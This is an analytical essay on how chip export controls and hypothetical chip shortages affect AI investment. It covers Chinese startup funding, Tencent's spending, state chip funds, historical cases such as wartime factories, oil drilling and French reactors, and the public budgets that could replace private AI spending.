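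The November rule on foreign data centers could matter more than the end of H200 shipments, because Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia. According to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the rule requires data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their users and adds licensing requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Tang writes that the rule took effect immediately, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a 90-day delay. Either way, it came too late to affect the spending figures below.

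### Startup funding fell before the controls began

The table compares private investment in AI companies, Tencent's capex and the main national funds that the Chinese government announced.

| Year | Private AI investment, China | Private AI investment, United States | Tencent's capex | New national funds in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $17.2bn | $52.9bn | 33bn yuan | |
| 2022 | $13.4bn | $47.4bn | 18bn yuan | |
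| 2023 | $7.8bn | $67.2bn | 24bn yuan | |
| 2024 | $9.3bn | $109.1bn | 77bn yuan | Third chip fund, 344bn yuan |
| 2025 | $12.4bn | $285.9bn | 79bn yuan | AI fund, 60bn yuan; venture fund, target about 1 trillion yuan |
| January–September 2026 | | | 166bn yuan | |

The 2025 investment figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the 2024 figures from its *AI Index 2025* (2025), and the rest from earlier editions. They cover venture capital and similar investments in private companies, so they leave out what Alibaba or Tencent spends on its own AI. Stanford also revises old figures, so comparisons between years are approximate.

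Private AI investment in China fell 22% in 2022, although the controls were in force for less than three months of that year. Stanford's 2024 AI Index reports that it fell 44% in 2023, the first full year of controls. Investment in Europe, where companies could buy any chip, fell 14% that year. Had China's investment fallen only as fast as Europe's, it would have been about $11.5 billion instead of $7.8 billion. The gap of almost $4 billion is a rough upper limit on the investment that Chinese startups lost to the controls in 2023, if Europe is a fair comparison.

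It probably isn't, because China had other troubles that Europe did not:

- **The property slump.** Developers began to default in 2021, and property investment fell by about 10% in each of the next three years. Households felt poorer and spent cautiously, which made almost any Chinese startup a worse bet.
- **The crackdown on technology companies.** In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. The next year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. Venture investors make most of their money when startups list, so they had good reason to stay away.
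- **American limits on investment.** In August 2023, President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese chips and certain kinds of AI. DIGITIMES, summarizing Stanford's 2025 findings, links these restrictions to weaker funding for Chinese AI startups. They would have reduced investment even if chips had been plentiful.

The worldwide AI boom pushed investment in China up, which may have hidden some of the damage from the chip controls. Private investment there grew 32% in 2025, much faster than Europe's 7%. Both fell further behind the United States, where investment grew 160%. Since Europe fell behind too, a lack of chips can't be the main reason for China's gap with the United States. Much of the American money went to a few labs such as OpenAI, and neither China nor Europe had startups that raised comparable sums.

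### Company budgets fell short, then soared

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, offers the best evidence because its managers explained how chip supply affected spending, but its largest cut came just before the controls began. In the third quarter of 2022, its capex was 2.4 billion yuan, about a third of its level a year earlier, as the company cut costs after the crackdown. Under the controls, capex grew from $3.4 billion in 2023 to $10.7 billion in 2024, according to RTÉ, while Tencent could still buy H20 chips.

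Tencent planned to spend a "low teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue on capital expenditure. It spent about 79 billion yuan, and its president, Martin Lau, told reporters that difficulty getting advanced chips had kept spending below plan (Mo and Kim, 2026, *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026*). Tencent's revenue was about 750 billion yuan, so if "low teens" meant 12 or 13%, it spent 11–19 billion yuan, or 12–19%, less than planned.

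The worst quarter was the third, when capex fell 24% from a year earlier, to 13 billion yuan. DealStreetAsia's *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results* quotes Lau as saying that Tencent kept scarce chips for its own use instead of renting them to cloud customers. According to Sun, he also told analysts that the company had enough chips for its internal needs. This is a small example of how a company could continue its own AI work during a shortage by taking chips from other users.

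Tencent did not spend the unused money on other AI projects that quarter, at least not on a scale visible in its accounts. Its net cash (cash minus debt) rose 37% in three months, to 102.4 billion yuan, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Most of that increase came from its profitable games and advertising businesses, since capex had fallen by only about 6 billion yuan from the previous quarter. The summary attributes the lower capex to chip availability, not a change in strategy.

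Tencent's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times as much as a year before. Eastmoney's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026) reports that the company also made large advance payments for computing power, which came to about 86 billion yuan, judging by Tencent's free cash flow figures with and without them. In three months, Tencent went from 58 billion yuan of net cash to almost 14 billion of net debt.

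It is hard to tell how much more hardware this bought. Lau said equipment prices were high and would stay high in 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Higher memory and chip prices could account for part of the 54% rise in Tencent's capex since the second quarter, when it had already reached about 53 billion yuan.

Tencent's spending in 2025 and 2026 shows that a shortage can lower or raise spending. In 2025, Tencent spent less than planned when it could not get as many advanced chips as it wanted. In 2026, its spending grew enormously when it could buy more equipment at higher prices or rent computing power instead. Its managers still complained about supply. Lau said that restrictions had reduced the advanced computing available in China and abroad, and that Tencent's next model might take longer as a result.

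Alibaba's capital spending also fell, from about 53 billion yuan in the fiscal year to March 2022 to about 34 billion in the next, then reached about 86 billion in the year to March 2025. In February 2025, while the controls were still in force, Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private and publishes no accounts, but the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that it had invested about 150 billion yuan that year and planned to invest 160 billion in 2026, around half of it in AI processors.

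All three companies kept pursuing AI despite the chip shortage. But they had large profits from games, shopping or advertising, so their spending is weak evidence of what outside investors would do.

### Most state money went into making chips

China's government was funding chips long before the controls. In 2014 it announced a plan to lead the world in semiconductors by 2030 and set up a national investment fund with about 139 billion yuan. It added a second fund in 2019 with 204 billion yuan and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or $47.5 billion, a figure also given in BestHub's *What the 2025 AI Index Reveals About AI’s Rapid Rise*. The third fund's investors include the finance ministry and the six largest state-owned banks. The funds were set up about five years apart, so China would probably have created a third without the controls, though perhaps a smaller one.

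Government money for AI itself was smaller and more scattered. The national AI fund, set up in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan, and the third chip fund is one of its investors, so the two amounts partly overlap. The venture fund announced that March has a much larger target, $138 billion according to Stanford HAI, but the government hopes to reach it over many years with help from local governments and private investors.

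Local governments also subsidize the use of computing power. In 2025, Shanghai offered 600 million yuan of vouchers for companies to rent it. The Financial Times reported that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. The cuts make up for the extra electricity these chips need to do the same work as Nvidia's.

Companies spent far more on AI hardware than these national funds did. If the third chip fund invested all its money over five years, it would spend about 69 billion yuan a year, less than Tencent's capex in the third quarter of 2026 alone. State banks also lend to the industry, and Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of support over five years. But borrowers have to repay loans, so they still need a profitable business or a guarantee.

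The property slump also makes it harder to isolate the effect of the chip restrictions on public funding. Local governments used to raise much of their money by selling land to developers, and this income fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. They therefore had less to invest in startups as private investors were pulling out. But national leaders wanted new industries to replace property as a source of growth, which probably brought more state credit to chips and AI.

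### Did state money lead, follow or replace private money?

China's government has long invested venture capital, mostly through guidance funds, which are state-initiated funds meant to earn a return and promote official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. The AI portion is more than the $131.8 billion of private AI investment Stanford counts in China from 2013 to 2025, though the periods and definitions differ. Since the guidance fund figures end in 2023, most of this money must have been invested before the chip controls could have had much effect.

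The estimate comes from research by Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024) compares government and private venture funds in China. Government funds invested across more of the country and chose companies whose earlier performance looked weaker. Those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors tended to follow government funds into a company, particularly when the fund came from the company's home region and the company had looked weak.

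This evidence suggests that private investment followed government investment. A government investment may have reassured private investors that a little-known company was sound, or that officials would help it. Alternatively, government funds may have been early to find promising companies that private investors would have backed anyway.

Using public money to attract private investors would be less helpful in a prolonged hardware shortage, because it works only if those investors still have money and expect AI to grow. If they left because no one could buy chips, a government's approval of one startup would not solve that problem.

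Private fund managers may not want the state as a partner either. Colonnelli, Li and Liu's *Investing with the Government* (2024) describes an experiment in which Chinese fund managers rated profiles of possible investors, knowing their answers would be used to match them with real investors. On average, managers disliked investors with government ties, mainly because they feared political interference. The best-performing private firms disliked them most. If this holds for AI, government money might go mostly to weaker companies while the strongest waited for private investors to return.

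A few cases come closer to the state replacing private investors. In January 2025, the United States put the Chinese AI lab Zhipu on a trade blacklist. Two months later, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into the company. That was more than half of the roughly 3 billion yuan it had lost in 2024. But Zhipu also had private backers, including Alibaba and Tencent, and the cities were competing to attract AI companies anyway. The deals show that local governments will fund a lab that a rival country has singled out, but not that they could fund a whole industry.

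### Shares in Chinese chipmakers soared

Investors at first treated the controls as bad news for China's chip industry. On October 10, 2022, the first trading day after the announcement, shares in the equipment maker Naura fell 10%, their exchange's daily limit. Over the next three years, however, it became clear that the controls were also keeping the strongest foreign competitor out of the market.

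Cambricon, which designs AI chips, gained the most attention. Its shares rose from about 55 yuan at the end of 2022 to more than 1,300 at the end of 2025. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was 4.6 billion yuan, about 25 times as much as a year earlier. Two other AI chip designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, listed in Shanghai in December 2025. Moore Threads shares rose 425% on their first day of trading, and MetaX shares rose almost 700% on theirs.

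These first-day gains exaggerate what investors thought the controls were worth to the companies, because companies listing in Shanghai often price their shares well below what buyers will pay, and only a small part of each company was on sale. The rise in share prices still supports the earlier inference that chipmakers able to keep producing would benefit from a shortage elsewhere. Investors were betting that these companies would sell far more chips, which would be impossible in a shortage that stopped all production.

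The labs' listings were more modest. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, raising about $560 million, and its shares rose 13% on the first day. MiniMax, a Shanghai lab with many users abroad, listed the next day, raising about $620 million, and its shares doubled. Both were losing a lot of money and had less access to advanced chips than American labs, so a lack of chips did not by itself deter investors. But they raised less than 1% of what Anthropic had raised by the time of its own listing, and the United States had just agreed to let China buy H200s.

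### How far the comparison holds

Chinese companies got around the controls in ways that would not work in a worldwide shortage that stopped factories everywhere, because neither foreign nor domestic suppliers could fill the gap. They stockpiled chips before new rules took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, terms set by Chinese regulators in 2020 required Nvidia to let them buy a year's supply. They also bought the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for them, rented better ones abroad and used a growing number of Chinese ones. James Mitchell, a senior Tencent executive, said in November 2026 that domestic chips already ran its efficient models well and handled far more work than he had expected a year earlier.

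Chinese labs were also trying to catch up with American ones, so they could see which methods worked and could expect more computing power to bring better models and more customers, as it had elsewhere. In a worldwide shortage, no one would be training much larger models, so investors would have to decide without that evidence whether to wait.

Investors could also easily imagine the controls ending, since the United States loosened them twice within a year and Chinese companies hoped to make enough chips themselves. This gave investors more reason to be patient than they would have in a shortage with no expected end. For all these reasons, the steady spending of Chinese companies probably makes such a shortage look less harmful to private investment than it would be.

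Two differences make China's case look worse instead. American investment limits cut off a source of funding that would stay open in a peacetime shortage. Chinese labs also had to compete with American labs that kept adding chips, so investors faced a real risk that the Chinese labs would fall behind. If the supply of chips stopped for everyone, American labs would lose that advantage, and Chinese labs might even look like a better investment than before.

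## When have governments taken over investment after a supply shock?

Governments have taken over investment when they thought a good was vital to national security and private companies would not risk enough of their own money to produce it. The United States did this in the Second World War, as did France after the oil shock of 1973. Private investors supplied the money when they expected high prices to bring a quick return, as in the American oil fields of the 1970s. After the telecom crash of 2001, nobody replaced the lost investment, because the United States already had far more cable than it could use.

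### American factories in the Second World War

The wartime shortage most like a loss of Taiwan's chips was in rubber. According to *The Public Role in Economic Transformation* (Bossie and Mason, 2020), Japan had captured 97% of America's rubber supply by early 1942, and a modern army could not move without tires. Steel, copper and aluminum ran short because military orders grew much faster than production. The country also had too few factories for aircraft, explosives and other weapons.

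Officials first expected private investors to pay for new factories. Military orders were very profitable, and banks had plenty of cash. But companies did not know how long the war would last or whether anyone would want the factories afterward. Machine tool makers remembered how the military suddenly canceled orders after the First World War. Garin and Rothbaum (2024) explain in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* that companies would invest in plants with a clear long-term use but balked at building huge ones in the scattered inland places the military preferred for safety.

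The government tried cheaper methods before it paid for factories itself. It let companies deduct the cost of essential plants from their taxable income over five years. Companies used this for $6.5 billion of facilities, but mostly for safe projects they would probably have built anyway. The government also offered to repay the cost of a new factory in 60 monthly installments. These payments began only after the factory was finished, so the company had to find a lender willing to take the early risk. Few lenders were willing, and the scheme covered only $342 million of facilities.

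In August 1940, the government's main lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, set up the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC). The DPC bought land, buildings and machines and leased them to private companies to run. *Financing Industrial Expansion for War* (White, 1949) describes the DPC's first lease, which gave the carmaker Packard $8 million of machinery for building aircraft engines. Packard paid $1,500 in rent for each engine it delivered to the US government. It could later buy the machines for their cost plus 4% interest a year, minus either 10% depreciation a year or the rent already paid, whichever gave the higher price. With simple interest, the price under the depreciation formula would be 70% of the original cost after five years. Packard did not have to buy, so if the war ended early, the government would be left with the machines.

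*Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (Henderson, 1946) reports that the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) had authorized almost $9 billion of plants and equipment by the end of 1945. Counting the armed services and other agencies, the government directly financed two thirds of the roughly $25 billion spent on industrial facilities during the war. In 1917–1919, it directly financed only about a tenth of $6 billion. White warns that this share is misleading because contractors in the First World War often added the cost of new factories to the prices they charged the government.

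The government had to do more in newer industries. Private companies made most of the investment in steel, often with public finance, while the government typically owned the new aircraft plants. It paid for essentially all the synthetic rubber and uranium enrichment plants, since those industries had barely existed before the war. The Defense Plant Corporation spent about $700 million on 51 rubber plants, and American synthetic rubber output rose more than thirtyfold between 1941 and 1945.

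Guarantees cost much less where the main obstacle was fear of losing customers. The DPC ordered about $1.9 billion of machine tools before anyone needed them and promised to take any that went unsold. Manufacturers bought nearly all of them, which kept the government's net cost under $3 million, according to Henderson. Banks also lent $10.3 billion to military contractors under guarantees from the armed services, and losses came to about 0.06%.

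### Rationing metal and stopping car production

More spending could not immediately increase the supply of metal, so the government also decided who got it. At first, officials rated each order by urgency, but they gave so many orders the top rating that the rating soon meant little. In November 1942, the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the war, announced the Controlled Materials Plan for steel, copper and aluminum.

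Under the plan, each government agency estimated how much metal its programs needed. The board compared the total with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. Agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors. The contractors passed numbered ration rights to their suppliers, who passed them on until the rights reached a mill. In the fourth quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply. The board allotted them 16.9 million.

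Many historians credit this plan with the huge growth in American arms production, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, argue that it came too late. It became compulsory only in July 1943, when monthly munitions output had reached 86% of its wartime peak. By then the metals were no longer very scarce, and some allotments went unused. Before the plan could start, the board had to find enough experienced people to run it. Rationing AI chips might be quicker, since a few companies own most of them.

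The US government ended some civilian production outright. It froze car sales on January 1, 1942, and stopped civilian car production the next month. Production did not resume until October 1945, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*. Before the order, carmakers had resisted switching to weapons because they feared losing customers to rivals that did not switch, according to Tassava's history of the war economy. The order removed that fear by ending civilian production at every carmaker at once.

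Rationing makes it harder to say how much private investment the state replaced. In the official national accounts, gross private investment fell from $18.1 billion in 1941 to $6.1 billion in 1943, while government investment rose from $10.8 billion to $39.1 billion. Most of the government's total was weapons and military bases, not factories. Private investment fell partly because the government's rationing kept companies from getting materials for civilian projects.

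The US government began to withdraw from investment as soon as the war ended. The DPC closed in July 1945, although its parent agency kept the plants until it could sell them. Business leaders had feared competition from government factories, so the law required officials to sell them where possible. Garin and Rothbaum find that 18 large plants sold by early 1947 fetched an average of about 40% of their construction cost. Ford did not want the $95 million bomber plant it had built and run at Willow Run in Michigan, and General Motors eventually bought it. The government kept many ammunition plants throughout the Cold War and sold the rubber plants, at a small profit, only in the mid-1950s.

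### The oil shocks of the 1970s

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States. The price of crude roughly quadrupled within months, and the Iranian revolution of 1979 set off another large increase. Oil was in short supply but still on sale.

Private companies responded by drilling more. EIA's table *U.S. Footage Drilled for Crude Oil, Natural Gas* shows 138 million feet of new wells in 1973 and 415 million in 1981. The increase would probably have come sooner without federal price controls, which kept most American oil below the world price. When the government began to lift them in June 1979, newly discovered oil sold for $28.81 a barrel instead of $13.86. Active drilling rigs rose from 1,929 that spring to 2,434 within months, according to Time's *Strippers take off because crude really pays*. Congress then taxed part of the producers' extra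 income, but drilling kept growing.

All this investment produced little additional oil. American output rose about 4% between 1980 and 1985, from 8.6 million to just under 9 million barrels a day, according to figures in World Oil's *Boom to bust*. Some of the new wells only offset declining output from old ones. Between December 1985 and July 1986, the average price of crude from OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, fell from $23.29 to $9.85 a barrel. American companies drilled 45% fewer wells in 1986 than in 1985.

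Lenders had started to suffer earlier. Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that had lent against almost any oil property, failed in July 1982, according to World Oil's *The last barrel*. Loans made while scarcity was pushing prices up were especially risky, which supports the earlier inference about lending against expensive used chips.

### Why the Synthetic Fuels Corporation failed

The US government left drilling to private companies and used public money for fuels they would not produce on their own. In 1979, President Jimmy Carter proposed an $88 billion program to make fuel from sources such as coal and shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. The goal was 2.5 million barrels a day by 1990, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*. The law he signed in June 1980 created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which started with about $15 billion. Its target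 was 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and roughly four times that by 1992.

The corporation mainly guaranteed loans and prices, so private companies still had to propose projects and risk some of their own money. By February 1983, the Congressional Research Service (1983) thought even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement. Resources' *Synfuels* (1983) counted only two large plants under construction, both started with government help that predated the corporation.

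One example is the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas equal to about 23,000 barrels of oil a day. The Department of Energy had guaranteed up to $2.02 billion of its debt, according to *Synthetic Fuels* (1984). The five energy companies that owned the plant defaulted in 1985 after energy prices fell. Because they left, the government took over the plant, which it sold to an electricity cooperative in 1988.

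Other companies had already begun to abandon synthetic fuels in mid-1982, when oil prices softened. Resources' *The Death of Synfuels* attributes the failure of synthetic fuels to poor management as well as prices. The Reagan administration also refused to add money, and large budget deficits made the unspent funds easy to cut. Congress took back $7.2 billion in 1984, and the corporation closed on April 18, 1986, according to EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*.

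### Why France kept building reactors

France had very little oil or gas. In March 1974, its government announced a rapid expansion of nuclear power. An official report that year, quoted by Global Chance, justified the program on grounds of cost, the trade balance, security of supply and national independence, only some of which depended on the price of oil.

The state-owned utility EDF built and ran the reactors, paying for them from electricity bills and borrowing. Private investors could lend to EDF without betting on a single plant or on future oil prices, because EDF had a near-monopoly on French electricity and could count on its customers to cover the cost.

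EDF connected 58 pressurized water reactors to the grid between 1977 and 1999. Building them cost nearly €100 billion in 2010 prices, including interest. By 1990, nuclear power supplied about three quarters of France's electricity. Grubler, in *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, attributes the short construction times to central decisions, standardized designs and stable rules. Even so, the cost of building a reactor, adjusted for inflation, rose substantially.

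The French state has never fully withdrawn. It sold a minority of EDF's shares in 2005 and bought them back in 2023. It also plans to provide a subsidized loan covering at least half the construction cost of a new series of reactors. EDF aims to open the first in 2038.

### The telecom crash of 2001

In the late 1990s, American telecom companies built long-distance networks for internet traffic that mostly did not arrive. According to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, the length of installed fiber grew about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. He showed that the popular claim that traffic was doubling every three months was false. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported that less than 3% of long-distance capacity was in use in April 2001.

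Investors then stopped funding telecom companies. Newswise's *Hands Off Telecom, Give Deregulation a Chance* reports that telecom shares lost about $2 trillion in value and that perhaps $700 billion of the $900 billion invested in the industry would never be recovered. Equipment suppliers' sales crashed because their customers had no reason to buy more, but total revenue from telecom services kept rising because people still made calls and used the internet.

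The government had no missing service to restore, so it did not replace the lost investment. Bankrupt companies generally kept their networks running, and new owners could buy the networks cheaply. Public money for more long-distance cable would have made the glut worse. American policy since 1996 had also relied on competition between private companies, and an analyst quoted by Newswise wanted the government to let the industry recover on its own.

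National security mattered, but protecting it required little money. In 2003, the Hong Kong company Hutchison Whampoa dropped its bid for a stake in Global Crossing, a bankrupt network operator, after American officials raised security concerns. The government could influence who owned the network without buying it. Congress did provide $7.2 billion for broadband in 2009, but as part of a recession package and mainly to help places with poor service.

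### When high prices are not enough

Wartime contracts and high oil prices both offered large profits, but only high oil prices attracted enough private investment. One likely reason is that a well can start producing within months, while a large factory may take so long to build that the shortage is nearly over by the time it opens.

Suppose two projects each cost $100 million. Once built, each operates for 14 years, earning $40 million a year until a five-year shortage ends and $5 million a year after that. At a 10% discount rate, a project that takes one year to build is worth about $134 million, because it gets four years of high profits. One that takes four years to build gets only one year of high profits and is worth about $47 million.

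Private investors would fund the quick project but not the slow one. A government could persuade them to fund the slow one by covering the $53 million gap or by guaranteeing profits of about $17 million a year after the shortage. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation tried similar guarantees but could not attract enough companies. EDF's captive customers served much the same purpose more reliably. The DPC owned the factories itself, so companies did not need to care what the factories would be worth in peacetime.

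The same reasoning applies to new leading-edge fabs, which would take longer to build than a three-year drought would last. Companies would build them only if they expected strong demand after the drought or had a government guarantee.

The table compares the cases on the conditions that seem to matter most.

| | Vital to security? | Did prices reward private investment? | Did the state control allocation? | Who paid for new capacity? |
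|---|---|---|---|---|
| US war factories | Yes | Only where plants had a peacetime use | Yes | Mostly the government |
| US oil drilling | Yes | Yes, especially after price controls eased | Partly, until 1981 | Private companies |
| US synthetic fuels | Yes, but less so once oil was cheap | Not without guarantees | No | Companies with public guarantees, for very few plants |
| French reactors | Yes | Not tested, because EDF dominated the market | Yes, through EDF | A state-owned utility |
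| US telecom after 2001 | Existing networks were enough | No | No | Almost nobody |

The US government paid most where it wanted something urgently and companies would not take the risk. Oil was vital too, but private companies were already drilling. Control over allocation seems a less important cause of public investment, since the government also regulated oil without paying for the wells. During the war, however, rationing made public investment much more effective by directing metal to the new factories. These few cases were chosen because they are well known, so they suggest a pattern but cannot prove it.

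The government also paid mainly for things it wanted to use or secure. The DPC financed aircraft plants and the aluminum they needed, but the government did not pay carmakers to keep developing new family cars. If this pattern held, an AI lab could expect large sums only if the government wanted its models. Otherwise, public money would go to new fabs, as most of it did in China.

### Which drought does each case resemble?

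Investment during a chip shortage would most resemble investment in oil fields in the 1970s. High prices would draw private money into new supply, and governments would subsidize slower projects that they considered strategic. But a fab takes much longer to build than a well takes to drill. Demand for chips is also less secure than demand for oil was, because AI labs pay for part of their computing with investors' money, whereas drivers needed gasoline even in a recession.

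The war drought resembles the Second World War, particularly the rubber shortage, because a war in Asia would again have cut off a vital import. But chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, whereas building a substitute for TSMC could take much longer than the whole American war effort. The United States also started with many idle workers, with almost 15% of the labor force unemployed in 1940. And no other kind of factory can switch to making advanced chips the way car factories could switch to making aircraft engines.

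In a war, governments might pay for chips, data centers and labs if generals considered AI as important as aircraft. If generals considered most AI a consumer product, governments might treat AI companies like the carmakers of 1942 and take their chips, engineers and electricity for other uses. A law passed in 1950 still gives American presidents some power to direct scarce goods to defense. A chip shortage caused by war could therefore greatly increase public investment in chips while leaving some AI labs with less money than before.

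No historical case closely matches the peacetime drought. France's nuclear reactor program is the best guide to what governments might do about supply, because France was at peace and wanted to depend less on imports for decades. But France could start from an American reactor design, while a country building its own chip industry might not be able to get the machines or the know-how. If an international agreement had caused the drought, governments that supported the agreement would not pay to end the drought.

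A peacetime chip shortage would resemble the telecom crash only in that new investment would collapse while existing equipment kept running. Fiber was worth little in 2001 because there was too much of it, whereas installed chips would be scarce and probably worth more. The surplus fiber is more comparable to empty data centers, which would also have far more capacity than anyone could use. Governments would have little reason to pay for more data centers until chips were available again.

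## How much of the lost money could governments replace?

Governments would have to spend far more than they do now to replace private investment in AI. The public AI budgets of the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea come to less than 3% of the nine largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026. But in a hardware shortage, governments wouldn't have to replace all the lost money, because much of it would have gone on chips that nobody could supply. Supporting labs, researchers and new chip factories would cost much less than replacing it all. A rich country could probably afford that, unless a war or a debt crisis came at the same time.

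### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is an American program to use AI in scientific research. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. The federal government has committed more than $5 billion to it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Over 15 agencies contribute grants, data and research facilities for work on subjects such as childhood cancer, the power grid and nuclear weapons.

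Not all of this is new money. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that most of the about $600 million in early awards from the program came from the department's regular budget. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that total federal funding for research will probably fall in 2027.

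The program also relies on private help. The Department of Energy (2026) counts over $800 million in commitments from partners, including computing time, cloud credits and access to AI models. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed agreements with the department. In a shortage, companies could sell the same computing time for much more, so they might contribute less.

Congress has been slow to add money so far, though it might act faster in an emergency. The administration requested $1.2 billion for a new office to run Genesis, but planned to take it from the Department of Energy's Office of Science. The House's spending bill gave the office nothing, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five spending bills on November 16, more than six weeks into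 the fiscal year. A week later, the program's director, Darío Gil, was still asking for more money (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

### How the sums compare

The table compares several public programs with the $957 billion that TrendForce expects the nine cloud companies to spend in 2026.

| Source of money | Amount announced or invested | Rough yearly amount | Share of $957 billion |
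|---|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | Over $5bn | $5bn, if spent in one year | 0.5% |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20bn | $5bn, if spread over five years | 0.5% |
| Japan, chips and AI | About 1.2 trillion yen for fiscal 2026 | $8bn | 0.8% |
| South Korea, AI budget | About 10 trillion won for 2026 | $7bn | 0.7% |
| Three Gulf sovereign funds | About $23bn in 2025 | $23bn | 2.4% |
| Total | | $48bn | 5% |

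Most of these figures are generous. The gigafactories are large European data centers for training AI models, and private companies would pay most of their cost. The Gulf figure, from Global SWF, a firm that tracks state investors, covers digital technology in general but counts only Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and the funds of Kuwait and Qatar. China's third chip fund would add roughly $10 billion a year. The table leaves out military spending on AI, which is substantial but mostly pays for using AI in weapons and other systems.

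The five American companies account for about $850 billion of the private total. Replacing all of it would cost slightly more than the regular US defense appropriations for fiscal 2026, which R&D World's *Data Infrastructure* gives as $838.7 billion. That is about 2.7% of American GDP, taking GDP as $32 trillion. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce now expects the nine companies' capex to grow 60% in 2027, up from an earlier forecast of 50%. Replacing the American part would then take about 4% of GDP.

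### What public money could buy

A hardware shortage would hold back some public AI spending too. The European Commission wants each gigafactory to have about 100,000 advanced AI chips. South Korea's government has been buying Nvidia chips for researchers and companies. The disputed $1.2 billion in the United States would help pay for several AI supercomputers, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026). If chips stopped arriving, these governments would struggle to spend money they have already set aside.

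Governments also could not release chips from a reserve. They softened the oil shock of 2026 by selling from their strategic stocks, but Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that chips are much harder to stockpile or substitute. A company that switches to a different chip may have to change its software and recertify its product.

Of the things governments could still pay for, computing time and research would probably come first.

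Renting computing time is quick because the chips are already running and governments already buy cloud services. The US military, for example, can order from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under contracts from 2022 worth up to $9 billion in total. If a leading training run still uses about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power, it would need about a million H100 equivalents. Renting them for three months at the drought rate assumed earlier, $4.70 an hour each, would cost about $10 billion. That is twice the Genesis commitments but only a little over 1% of US defense appropriations.

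Renting chips would not create more computing power, however. If a government took a share *s* of the world's chips, rents would rise until other users gave up the same amount:

new rent ÷ old rent = (1 − *s*)^(−1/*e*)

Here *e* is the percentage by which private use falls when rent rises by 1%. If a government took 10% of all chips and *e* were 0.5, which is a guess, rent would rise by about 23%, from $4.70 to $5.80. The government would pay about $140 billion a year, assuming 70% use as before, and private users would pay about $130 billion more for 10% less computing. Much of the public money would therefore go to chip owners as scarcity rent. A government could avoid this by capping rents or ordering owners to serve it first, but other users would still lose the computing time.

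Governments can also award research grants within months. The Department of Energy was inviting proposals for about $293 million of Genesis projects in April 2026 and had chosen 278 projects by July. In October it announced $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. These sums are small by AI labs' standards, but grants for more efficient software would be especially useful during a hardware shortage.

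Factory subsidies would take the longest to have an effect. Carmakers began to run short of chips in late 2020. Congress responded with the CHIPS Act, which included $39 billion for factory subsidies, but didn't pass it until August 2022. The government finalized its grant to TSMC in November 2024, long after the car industry's shortage had ended. Because factories bring jobs and reduce dependence on Taiwan, governments would probably announce subsidies for them early in a new shortage, but pay out most of the money over several years.

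Keeping companies alive would probably come last. It would be unpopular, and a government can wait until an important company is about to fail.

### A smaller bill

The table gives an example of what a government might pay each year for the things money could still buy. The amounts are illustrative.

| What the government pays for | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| A million H100 equivalents, running all year at $4.70 an hour | $41bn |
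| New chip factories, on the scale of TSMC's planned investment in 2026 | $55bn |
| 10,000 researchers at $1 million each | $10bn |
| The losses of two labs at $30 billion each, as in the earlier example where half the lab's rents doubled | $60bn |
| Total | $166bn |

This sum is only 17% of the nine companies' capex for 2026, but it would pay for a large national AI effort. It is more than 30 times the Genesis commitments, about a fifth of US defense appropriations and about 0.5% of US GDP. The United States could afford it if Congress considered AI important enough. Most smaller countries could not fund such an effort alone, though they might rent computing time or help pay for a factory.

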